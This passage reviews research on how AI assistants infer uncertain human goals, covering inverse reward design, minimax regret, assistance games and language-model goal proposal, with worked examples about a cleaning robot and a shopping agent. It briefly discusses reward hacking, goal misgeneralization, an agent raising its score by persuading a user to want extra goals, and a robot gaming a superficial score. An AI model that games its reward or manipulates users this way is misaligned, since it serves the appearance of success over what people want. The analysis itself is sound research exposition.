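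"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava, but the training maps contained no lava. In a second version, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that followed a reward based only on the first sensor could head for the lava. The cautious robot considered that a reward based on the other sensor would have worked equally well in training, so it went to the target that both sensors identified.

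Two harder versions had no lava feature. Each kind of terrain produced 50 noisy readings. The designer intended a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers either fitted a reward directly to 1,000 sample readings or first trained a classifier to label the terrain as target, dirt or grass.

The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, and fitting the reward to raw readings worked about as well as having a lava feature. Every method did much worse with the classifier, because the classifier could label lava as the target before the robot evaluated it. The paper gives the lava rates as bar charts, without exact figures. The experiments used no human designers, and in the two simpler versions the researchers picked the written reward at random. The results are good evidence that the planning is cautious, but they can't show whether engineers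 make the kind of mistakes the model assumes.

The method works without a lava feature only if some combination of the existing features would penalise lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain as red, green and blue values. Probably no simple weighting of those three numbers matches what Alice wants, so the true reward would be missing from the candidates, and being cautious about the remaining candidates wouldn't make up for its absence. The researchers also acknowledge that the robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, along with bad ones.

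Collecting written rewards for several situations can narrow the posterior and so reduce needless caution. In his 2021 thesis, Hadfield-Menell multiplies the likelihoods of rewards written separately for each training map. Thirty people adjusted sliders until a simulated robot followed a path they had been shown. When they could write a separate reward for each of five maps, the robot had lower regret on 100 new maps than when they had to write one reward for all five (p < 0.01). They also worked faster and found the process easier, rating its ease 5.49 out of 7, against 2.35. A study of 60 people with a simulated robot arm found the same advantages. All the participants were matching a reward that the robot could represent, so neither study tested what happens when a feature is missing.

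Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a related form of caution a numerical guarantee. They start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving, and assume that the written and true rewards have a correlation of r in the situations it visits. The robot then maximises the lowest true reward consistent with that correlation. Measured in standard deviations,

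improvement over the reference ≥ r × x − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − x²),

where x is the gain in written reward and χ² measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference. Suppose r is 0.6 and x is 1. If χ² is 1.25, the true reward rises by at least 0.2, but if χ² is 5, it could fall by 1. The guarantee covers only behaviour that stays within situations the reference policy visits, because outside them the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. For Alice's robot, that rules out both the lava and the gold.

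### A new rug and a misleading prior

Suppose Maya wrote a reward for her cleaning robot when her flat had only bare floors, and she has now bought a rug. She may want the rug spotless, treated gently, or left untouched. The written reward provides no evidence about rugs, so the robot relies on its prior, which assigns 0.98 to "spotless" and 0.01 to each of the others. Maya actually wants the rug treated gently.

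| Option | Value if "spotless" | Value if "gentle" | Value if "untouched" | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Brush lightly | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Leave alone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A robot that maximises expected reward vacuums the rug, expecting 0.98 points and earning none, while one that considers the worst of all three candidates leaves it alone. But if the second robot draws only 50 candidates from its posterior, there is a 36% chance that all of them are "spotless", in which case it vacuums too. With 500 draws, it leaves the rug alone more than 99% of the time. The bad prior still has an effect, because the robot needs more samples to find the candidates that the prior nearly excluded.

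Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out another weakness of worst-case planning. Adding the same amount to every value in one column doesn't change what Maya would prefer under that candidate, but it can change what the robot does. In the table, leaving the rug alone is worth 0.3 in every column. If the designer instead shifts each column so that vacuuming is worth zero, the lowest values become 0 for vacuuming, −0.3 for brushing and −0.7 for leaving the rug alone, and the cautious robot vacuums. The option used as the reference point, with the same value in every column, becomes the default. In the lava tests, the best reference point was the robot's typical behaviour in training, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

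Minimax regret doesn't have this problem. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret as the gap between a policy's value and the best achievable value in the same decision problem. The robot picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Shifting a column changes both values equally, so regret stays the same. In the example, the robot brushes the rug, because that limits its regret to 0.3 points. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) gives another reason to prefer regret. A situation in which every policy scores badly can dominate worst-case planning, but it adds no regret and so doesn't affect a choice based on minimax regret. However, the robot ignores probabilities. If the prior of 0.98 were accurate, brushing would score about 0.28 points less per evening on average than vacuuming.

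Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply this idea to reward learning. Their method keeps every reward compatible with the feedback, assigns no probabilities to them, and minimises the largest possible loss. It also reports the size of that loss. If 0.3 points is too much to risk on the rug, the robot needs more feedback before it acts. The figure applies only to these three options, though. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a regret bound for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another, so the robot would have to recalculate the figure if Maya bought a steam cleaner.

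Minimax regret can also protect against a misleading mix of training situations. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Ordinary training may produce a mouse that goes to the corner whether or not the cheese is there, because the mazes that reveal this mistake are too rare to affect its average score much. Minimax training looks for the mazes with the highest regret, which are the ones that reveal the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is within ε of the best policy for any mix of the available mazes. Existing training methods fall short of that ideal and sometimes still produce policies that pursue the wrong goal. The proof also assumes that training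 reliably rewards the true goal, even in the rare mazes, and Maya's robot lacks that information.

If "spotless" were the only reward on the robot's list, all of these rules would lead it to vacuum the rug.

### Learning with no prior at all

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* drops the prior and has the robot learn from the rewards it receives. Before a game of T rounds starts, an adversary may choose the person's preference for each round from a known list of N. In each round the person acts, the robot responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The robot sees the reward but never the preference.

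The benchmark is the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight. The person's strategy assigns an action to each preference, and the robot's assigns a response to each of her actions. The shortfall is the assistance regret:

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward actually earned).

The factor α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, for computational reasons. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward eventually reaches at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned.

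Suppose Maya can leave either a green or a red card by the door each evening. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Maya runs a planner on her preferences so far. It picks a card for each preference and a rug treatment for each card.
2. She leaves the card that the plan assigns to tonight's preference.
3. The robot keeps a separate learner for each card. The learner for tonight's card picks a treatment, and only that learner updates on the resulting score.
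4. The planner changes its plan rarely, roughly √T times in T rounds, and the robot's learners adapt fast enough to follow each change.

The number of possible pairs grows exponentially with the number of preferences and actions, so the planner can't try them all in a large game. The robot's strategy amounts to a menu with one treatment per card, from which Maya picks the best for that evening. The planner relies on the diminishing returns from adding treatments to this menu. Over three evenings, one with each preference, a menu with only vacuuming earns 1 point, and adding "leave alone" raises this to 1.6. Adding "leave alone" to a menu that already offers vacuuming and brushing raises the total only from 2 to 2.1. Fast methods for problems with diminishing returns can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best total. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction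 with slowly growing regret, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in the class NP. With two cards and three treatments there are only 72 pairs, so Maya could search them all and avoid this loss.

The total regret is at most the planner's own regret plus what the robot loses while it catches up with new plans. The second term is larger and makes the bound grow as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. The bound falls to √T if Maya and the robot agree on a code beforehand. Whenever the plan changes, Maya plays a prearranged random string of cards, then a sequence that spells out the new menu, and the robot adopts it without experimenting. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because even with a single card, the robot needs many evenings to tell whether one preference is slightly more common than another.

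These are long-run guarantees. If the constant hidden in the first bound were 1, Maya's game would need more than 100 million rounds before the bound fell below one point a round, the most anyone could lose. With the code, it would need about a million. The 63% guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for her rug. It is a share of the total, so it depends on where the designer sets zero. With the values in the table, a robot that brushed the rug every evening would meet the guarantee whatever she wanted.

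In practice a learner can do much better than its bound. The table shows how many points each robot would lose over 100 evenings, compared with the best treatment, if Maya's preference never changed. The last robot is a simplified learner that tries each treatment once and keeps the best. The paper's robot would lose more than this simplified learner because it has to keep checking for changes.

| Robot | Loss if "spotless" | Loss if "gentle" | Loss if "untouched" |
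|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected reward (vacuums) | 0 | 80 | 30 |
| Plans for the worst of the three (leaves alone) | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Minimises its largest regret (brushes) | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Tries each treatment once | 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Most of the learner's advantage comes from seeing the score. If the robot with the misleading prior could see it too, it would vacuum once, score zero and rule out "spotless". It would then brush the rug. If Maya wanted the rug treated gently, the robot would lose 0.8 points in total, which is less than the learner loses. The learner has a greater advantage when the list of candidates is wrong. If vacuuming scored 0.5, which none of the three candidates predicts, updating by Bayes' rule would eliminate all three, while the learner would record the score and try the next treatment.

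The robot in the paper therefore needs only its own options and the scores, not a prior or a list of candidates. The human's planner, however, uses the list of N preferences and the reward function, and she has to follow its plan. Someone or something must also supply an accurate score every evening, which an ordinary assistance game doesn't provide. If Maya forgets to score the robot's work, the robot has no score to learn from that evening. If she judges only how the rug looks from the door, it will learn to make the rug look good from there.

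The guarantee also requires that Maya's preferences not depend on what happens in the game. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, then with three preferences and two cards there are games in which any pair of algorithms scores at least T/6 points less than the best fixed pair. Maya isn't an adversary, but she might well want the rug left alone tonight because the robot brushed it badly yesterday, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

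Finally, the reward in each round of this model depends only on that round's preference and actions, so no action can reduce the reward available in later rounds. A robot that learns by trying every treatment will vacuum the rug at least once. If vacuuming ruins the rug, the regret bound includes at most one lost point for it, even though the robot can no longer treat the rug gently on the other 99 evenings.

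## Language models as a source of candidate goals

A robot that learns from scores needs no list of candidate goals, but few people will score its work every evening. Without scores, it has to infer what they want, and in most of the cases so far a designer listed the possible goals. Several groups of researchers now have a language model propose goals in ordinary words during the interaction. Nobody has to think of cheap electricity or a grandmother's china beforehand, because the model can propose goals involving either. Like teaching a robot arm a missing feature, this adds candidates instead of reweighting the old ones.

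Using a language model to propose candidate goals removes the limit on which goals the robot could consider. But the robot can still act only on goals the model proposes, so the true goal may be missing even though the model could have proposed it.

### Guessing a word from a few blocks

People solve a similar problem when they try to work out someone's goal by watching them. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how people do this using a game called Block Words. The player watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word they are spelling. The blocks in each round can spell between 145 and 807 English words, and the player gets no list of them.

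The researchers' model of the player proposes a few words the player might be spelling and then checks them. The proposals come from a statistical model of letter sequences, much simpler than a language model, which completes whatever the player has just stacked. If the player puts an "i" on top of "nk", it may propose "pink". Bayesian inverse planning then checks each word by calculating how probable the moves would be if the player were planning, more or less rationally, to spell it. If the player next puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" loses most of its probability, because someone spelling "pink" would be unlikely to cover a letter they still needed.

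Each new proposal gets the weight

weight = P(word) × P(moves | word) ÷ Q(word),

where Q(word) is the probability that the letter model proposes it. Dividing by Q stops a word from gaining weight merely because the letter model proposes it often. Suppose two words are equally likely and explain the moves equally well, but the letter model proposes the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. The second word then gets nine times the weight whenever it appears, which evens things out over many proposals. But if the player considers only two new words after a move, there is an 81% chance that neither is the second word, and the correction can't help a word that never comes up.

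A hundred people played, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the players' guesses with the model's. The overlap score is 1 for identical guesses and 0 for completely different ones. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other. Against the participants' guesses, the model scored 0.33 to 0.36, an exact calculation over every possible word scored 0.31, and the letter model alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. These gaps are small, and the researchers had tuned the settings to fit the same human guesses. Scenarios like "pink" give clearer evidence. People did considerably better in them than the letter model alone, so they must have been checking their guesses against the moves.

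The version that kept only two guesses at a time matched people most closely. With so few guesses, it also kept favouring the wrong one, as people did, when the first moves only cleared blocks out of the way but happened to suggest a word.

The quality of the guesses mattered most when there were few of them. With two guesses, the model gave the true word an average probability of 0.153 when it completed the latest stack and 0.115 when it completed a randomly chosen one. With fifty guesses, the figures were 0.176 and 0.160. More guesses can largely make up for poor ones when there are only a few hundred possible words, but many goals, such as what someone wants for dinner, have no such limit on the possibilities.

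### A list that changes with the conversation

Ma and colleagues use a language model to propose candidate goals. Their open-universe assistance game, introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, replaces the fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change as people talk. The shared reward is the number of current goals that the robot has satisfied. In their example, a user asks a shopping agent to "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for twelve, adds "no dairy" after a question, and later names some brands.

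This suits people who work out what they want by talking about it, but the simple count creates two problems. It weights every goal equally, so a vanilla cake made with butter scores as well as a dairy-free chocolate one, even if the butter would make a guest ill. And because conversation can add goals, an agent could raise its count by persuading the user to want sprinkles. Ma and colleagues use goals as a practical starting point and say the framework extends to richer descriptions of what people want.

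Exact inference in such a game is intractable, so Ma and colleagues approximate it with GOOD ("GOals from Open-ended Dialogue"). They don't claim that it finds the best behaviour or converges on the user's true goals. GOOD keeps several lists, each a guess at everything the user wants. After each round, a language model writes new lists of up to eight items, which may include things the user hasn't mentioned. GOOD also prompts the model to delete lists that look unlikely, unreasonable, unsafe or repetitive.

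GOOD then ranks what is left. In the simpler version, the model just names the likeliest list. In the other, it compares lists two at a time, as in a tournament. An outright winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If the model judges both lists equally likely, each gets one win point, and if it judges them equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. GOOD treats a list's true win rate as unknown and describes it with a Beta distribution, a standard way to estimate a success rate:

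a = win points + 1, b = loss points + 1,

mean = a ÷ (a + b), variance = ab ÷ ((a + b)² × (a + b + 1)).

By default, the agent acts on lists with a mean of at least 0.85 and a variance of at most 0.02. It deletes lists that reach five loss points and can ask the user about the rest. It always keeps a placeholder called "Baseline", which stands for some other goal that nobody has written down. The model is instructed to prefer this placeholder to any list that looks unlikely.

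### A cake for twelve

Suppose Maya has asked for a dairy-free vanilla cake for twelve, and GOOD has three lists besides the placeholder. The table shows a plausible result if the model compares every pair. GOOD normally samples only 30% of the pairs to save money.

| List | Win points | Loss points | Mean | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, for twelve, no dairy | 6 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.012 | The agent acts on it |
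| Baseline | 4 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.026 | Stays |
| Vanilla, for twelve, butter icing | 0 | 5 | 0.143 | 0.015 | GOOD deletes it |
| Chocolate, for twelve, with cream | 0 | 5 | 0.143 | 0.015 | GOOD deletes it |

The agent goes shopping with the first list. One of Maya's guests can't eat nuts, but she hasn't thought to mention it, and the agent replaces the milk with almond milk. None of the lists covered nuts, so comparing them couldn't have penalized the first list for the omission. The placeholder didn't help either, because the first list fitted everything Maya had said.

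Low variance doesn't show that the model has interpreted Maya correctly. In an ordinary estimate, variance falls as evidence comes in, but here it falls whenever the model answers another comparison, even if Maya has said nothing new. The agent needs only three outright wins to act, and all three can come from the same few lines of conversation. The model would keep giving the same answer even if it had misinterpreted those lines. The same rule can also delay a correct list, which needs eight wins to qualify after one mistaken loss.

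### Groceries, household chores and code

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on 35 invented users: ten shoppers, ten users of a simulated household robot, ten people who wanted Python functions and five who wanted a bug fixed in existing software. A language model played each user from a written profile and was told not to reveal the user's preferences too quickly. The two baseline agents had no goal lists; one worked from the full conversation and the other from a summary.

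Language models also judged the results. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the baselines on the task itself, at a slightly higher cost per round. The evaluation included seven configurations of GOOD but only one of each baseline, so GOOD had more chances to come out ahead. GOOD also scored far higher for interpretability, but the judge was instructed to treat the absence of visible goals as a failure, and the baselines had no goals to display.

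People rated some of the shopping carts and robot actions too.

| Method | Carts, people | Carts, model judge | Robot actions, people | Robot actions, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 65% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| GOOD with tournament | 75% | 82% | 63% | 76% |
| GOOD, model names the likeliest | 77% | 84% | 62% | 48% |

The human ratings are the best evidence for GOOD, which beat the full conversation by at least 10 points in both domains. They are weaker evidence that the judge agrees with people. Ma and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between human and judge scores, but each is based on only three pairs of averages, and three pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least as strong as 0.85 about a third of the time. In the robot domain, the two versions of GOOD differed by 28 points in the judge's scores but by only 2 in the human ratings.

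A good average score can also hide a dangerous omission. Zoe, an invented shopper, is allergic to nuts. One forbidden ingredient lowers a perfect score for her cart from 10 to 8, so a cart with almonds could still look like a success.

### Recognising the right goal and thinking of it

Ma and colleagues also tested the ranking step by itself, on 30 multiple-choice questions with five answers each. In the first condition, they reworded every answer four times, which gave 20 candidates, four of them correct. In the second, a model wrote ten candidates from the question alone, so the candidates might not include the right answer. Figures are averages over three runs, and ranges cover two different models.

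| Method | Right answer among the candidates | Model writes the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 100% | 33.3% |
| Naming the likeliest candidate | 58.9–63.3% | 32.2–34.4% |
| Giving each candidate a probability | 55.6–61.1% | 26.7–33.3% |
| Answering from the full question, no candidates | Not applicable | 36.7% |
| Answering from a summary, no candidates | Not applicable | 33.3% |

In the second condition, the tournament did no better than answering the question directly. The difference between 33.3% and 36.7% is one question out of 30.

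A method can choose the right answer only if it is on the list, so

accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the right answer is on the list,

where coverage is the share of questions for which the model wrote the right answer. If the tournament still ranked perfectly, coverage was 33%. If it picked the right answer only 60% of the time when it could, coverage was 56%. The overall accuracy can't tell these apart, because the two conditions differ in more than coverage. The second had half as many candidates, and the wrong ones were answers that a model had itself come up with, which may be harder to reject than a question-setter's.

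Low coverage is still the likelier explanation. The tournament beat the other ranking methods by at least 36 points when the list included the right answer, but had no clear lead when the model wrote the list, as one would expect if the model's lists usually lacked the right answer. However, the questions have fixed answers, and nobody could object to a wrong one. In a real conversation, Maya might notice the almond milk and object.

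Asking a language model for more candidate goals may not help much. *HypoSpace* (2025) measured what share of the hypotheses compatible with some evidence a model can produce. On hard logic problems, GPT-4o found about 14% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 50%. Making the output more random changed little, and allowing more guesses didn't reliably raise the share. Both models are old, and logic problems are unlike people's wishes, but the result suggests that a long list of candidate goals may still lack variety.

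Models can miss a person's goals even when they are given all the possibilities. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment. The chatbot immediately uses all the money in the person's current account, which triggers overdraft fees. In the paper's experiments, models were given the plan a person had expected and had to work out which of its results the person wanted. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest overall, found 44% to 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem, but identified exactly the right set in only 15% to 56% of cases. Mistral-Small-24B added goals the person didn't have in 82% of its answers to one type of problem. None of the models asked a question until the researchers told them to, and asking then helped a lot on some types of problem.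 All the models were much smaller than the leading ones, so these figures may be a poor guide to how the best systems perform.

### The model's habits as a prior

GOOD has no explicit prior, but its language model's tendency to propose some goals more often than others acts as one. A common wish is likely to appear on the first list, while a rare one may never appear. The Block Words model corrects for this among the words it has proposed by dividing by Q. GOOD doesn't, so if the language model writes five versions of a vanilla cake and one of a lavender cake, vanilla has five chances to be chosen.

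The model's judgement of which list is likelier also relies on a human model, since it depends on what people with different goals would say. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of GOOD, makes this human model explicit. A language model role-plays a person with each candidate goal, and the probability it gives to the user's words serves as the likelihood. If the candidates are cocoa and noodles and the user says "I'd like something sweet", cocoa becomes more probable.

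The catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", gives no definite probability to anything a person does. The earlier version also addresses this problem, by having the language model role-play a person with no stated goal. This "Unspecified Goal" competes with the other candidate goals. If the user asks for something refreshing, those words fit a person with no stated goal better than someone who wants cocoa or noodles, so the system takes no action until it has proposed new goals.

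The Unspecified Goal works only when every listed goal fits worse than no goal at all. Suppose "vegan cake" is on the list and Maya says "no milk, please". The vegan goal explains her words well enough to win, so the system has no reason to consider that she wants a cake with eggs but no dairy. In a ranking test like the later one, adding the Unspecified Goal lowered accuracy only from 94.4% to 93.2%. The true goal was always on the list, so the test shows that the placeholder rarely displaces a true goal, but not whether it wins when the true goal is missing. The revised version of GOOD avoids the vegan cake problem by proposing new lists every round.

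The probabilities that language models assign to whole sentences are also an unreliable measure of what someone means. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that these probabilities often change with typos or the length of the text. Their method asks a model to rate from 0 to 10 how well each possible intention fits the conversation. This avoids the problem with typos, but it is no closer to a tested account of how people talk.

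*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that the probabilities models give in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as adding up to one or staying the same when a possibility is described differently. Stronger models are mostly consistent within one conversation, but without step-by-step reasoning they don't update accurately on evidence. Both findings matter for GOOD because it compares each pair of lists in a separate prompt, and in its main tests the model that ranked the lists was small and used little or no reasoning.

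Training can make a model's choices look more Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that many different beliefs can lead to the same choice, so sensible recommendations don't prove that the model's uncertainty is right.

Finally, the deletion step can remove the person's true goal. One of the invented shoppers chooses dinner by tarot cards and mood, and a prompt that tells a model to delete unreasonable goals could easily remove what this shopper wants. Deletion is less final than a prior of zero, because the model can write the same list again. If Maya's dairy-free guest cancels and she asks for butter icing after all, the deleted list can come back. But an unusual goal comes back only if the model generates it a second time.

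### Every building in the grid

A designer can also cover a huge number of goals without listing them. Laidlaw and colleagues gave their Minecraft assistant a neural network that predicts the probability of each of ten block types at each of 1,100 positions in a grid. Any building that fits in the grid is therefore a candidate. Training penalises the network heavily for giving the correct block a probability close to zero, so an unfamiliar house normally remains possible and a correction can make it more likely. In a study with real players, the assistant removed misplaced blocks after a player broke one or two similar ones. Players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper.

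GOOD could represent a wish that no arrangement of blocks can capture, but its list of candidate goals might not include that wish. The Minecraft assistant doesn't need a language model to propose the right house, as long as the house fits within the grid. A closed format is therefore attractive when designers know what kind of thing people will want.

Laidlaw and colleagues also checked their human models against people, a check that GOOD still lacks. They recorded 18 building sessions by five players. Models of near-perfect players predicted the recorded moves badly, with an average log loss of 6.5 or more, while models that imitated the recorded players scored about 2. The final assistant was trained with a human model that combined imitation and planning. This model predicted people nearly as well as the imitation models did and built at about the players' speed. Users of GOOD could run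 a similar check by recording what people with known goals say and measuring how often the language model's comparisons favour the right list.

### Misreadings that persist

People can correct misunderstandings during a conversation, but language models often make poor use of this opportunity. *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, a 2026 paper on repairing conversations, cites a finding by Philippe Laban and colleagues that models settle early on a wrong reading of a vague request and struggle to recover. The paper suggests that models rely too much on their own earlier replies, and proposes locating and repairing the turn where the misreading began.

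*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a gap between how a particular user talks and how a model trained for the average user interprets it. It also notes that the simulated users in Laban and colleagues' tests didn't correct the model's wrong assumptions. People who do correct them may get better results, though they have to notice the mistake first.

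Changes of mind cause a related problem. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user revises or withdraws requests. Over 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated information. Eight models solved fewer tasks this way than when they received the same final request in one message. Given a correct summary of what the user now wanted, they solved more tasks, but still fewer than with the single message. An up-to-date goal list may therefore not be enough for GOOD either, because its planner also receives the whole conversation and could still put butter icing in the cart after Maya has decided against it.

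### Deciding when to ask

Asking a question is the obvious remedy, but a robot needs a way to decide when asking is worthwhile. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that models ask more often when their stated beliefs are more spread out. However, those beliefs predict the models' mistakes too weakly to be a reliable basis for deciding when to ask.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate the value of a question directly. In one version of their method, called REVOIR, a language model proposes five possible intentions and gives each a weight. It then simulates how a user with each intention would answer, and estimates how much better the assistant's next action would be. The assistant asks only if

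expected reward after the answer − cost of asking and answering > expected reward of acting now.

If the user can correct the assistant afterwards, the right-hand side includes the benefit of that correction.

The same reasoning led Maya's household robot to ask "clean or quiet?", and it has the same flaw here. If none of the five intentions mentions nuts, the simulated users will probably all give the same answer to a question about allergies, so the question appears worthless. The method also estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the largest weight. An assistant that gives a wrong intention a weight of 0.9 therefore expects a correction only 10% of the time, however wrong that intention is.

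Even so, REVOIR did well in tests with simulated users, including a household planning task in which each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When the model saw examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as they reasoned more, apparently because they spent the extra reasoning on composing an answer.

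REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when it had examples of other users, and 49.5% without them. The examples may have improved the weights as well as the proposals, but the result suggests that showing the model what other people turned out to want is a practical way to widen the list of candidate goals.
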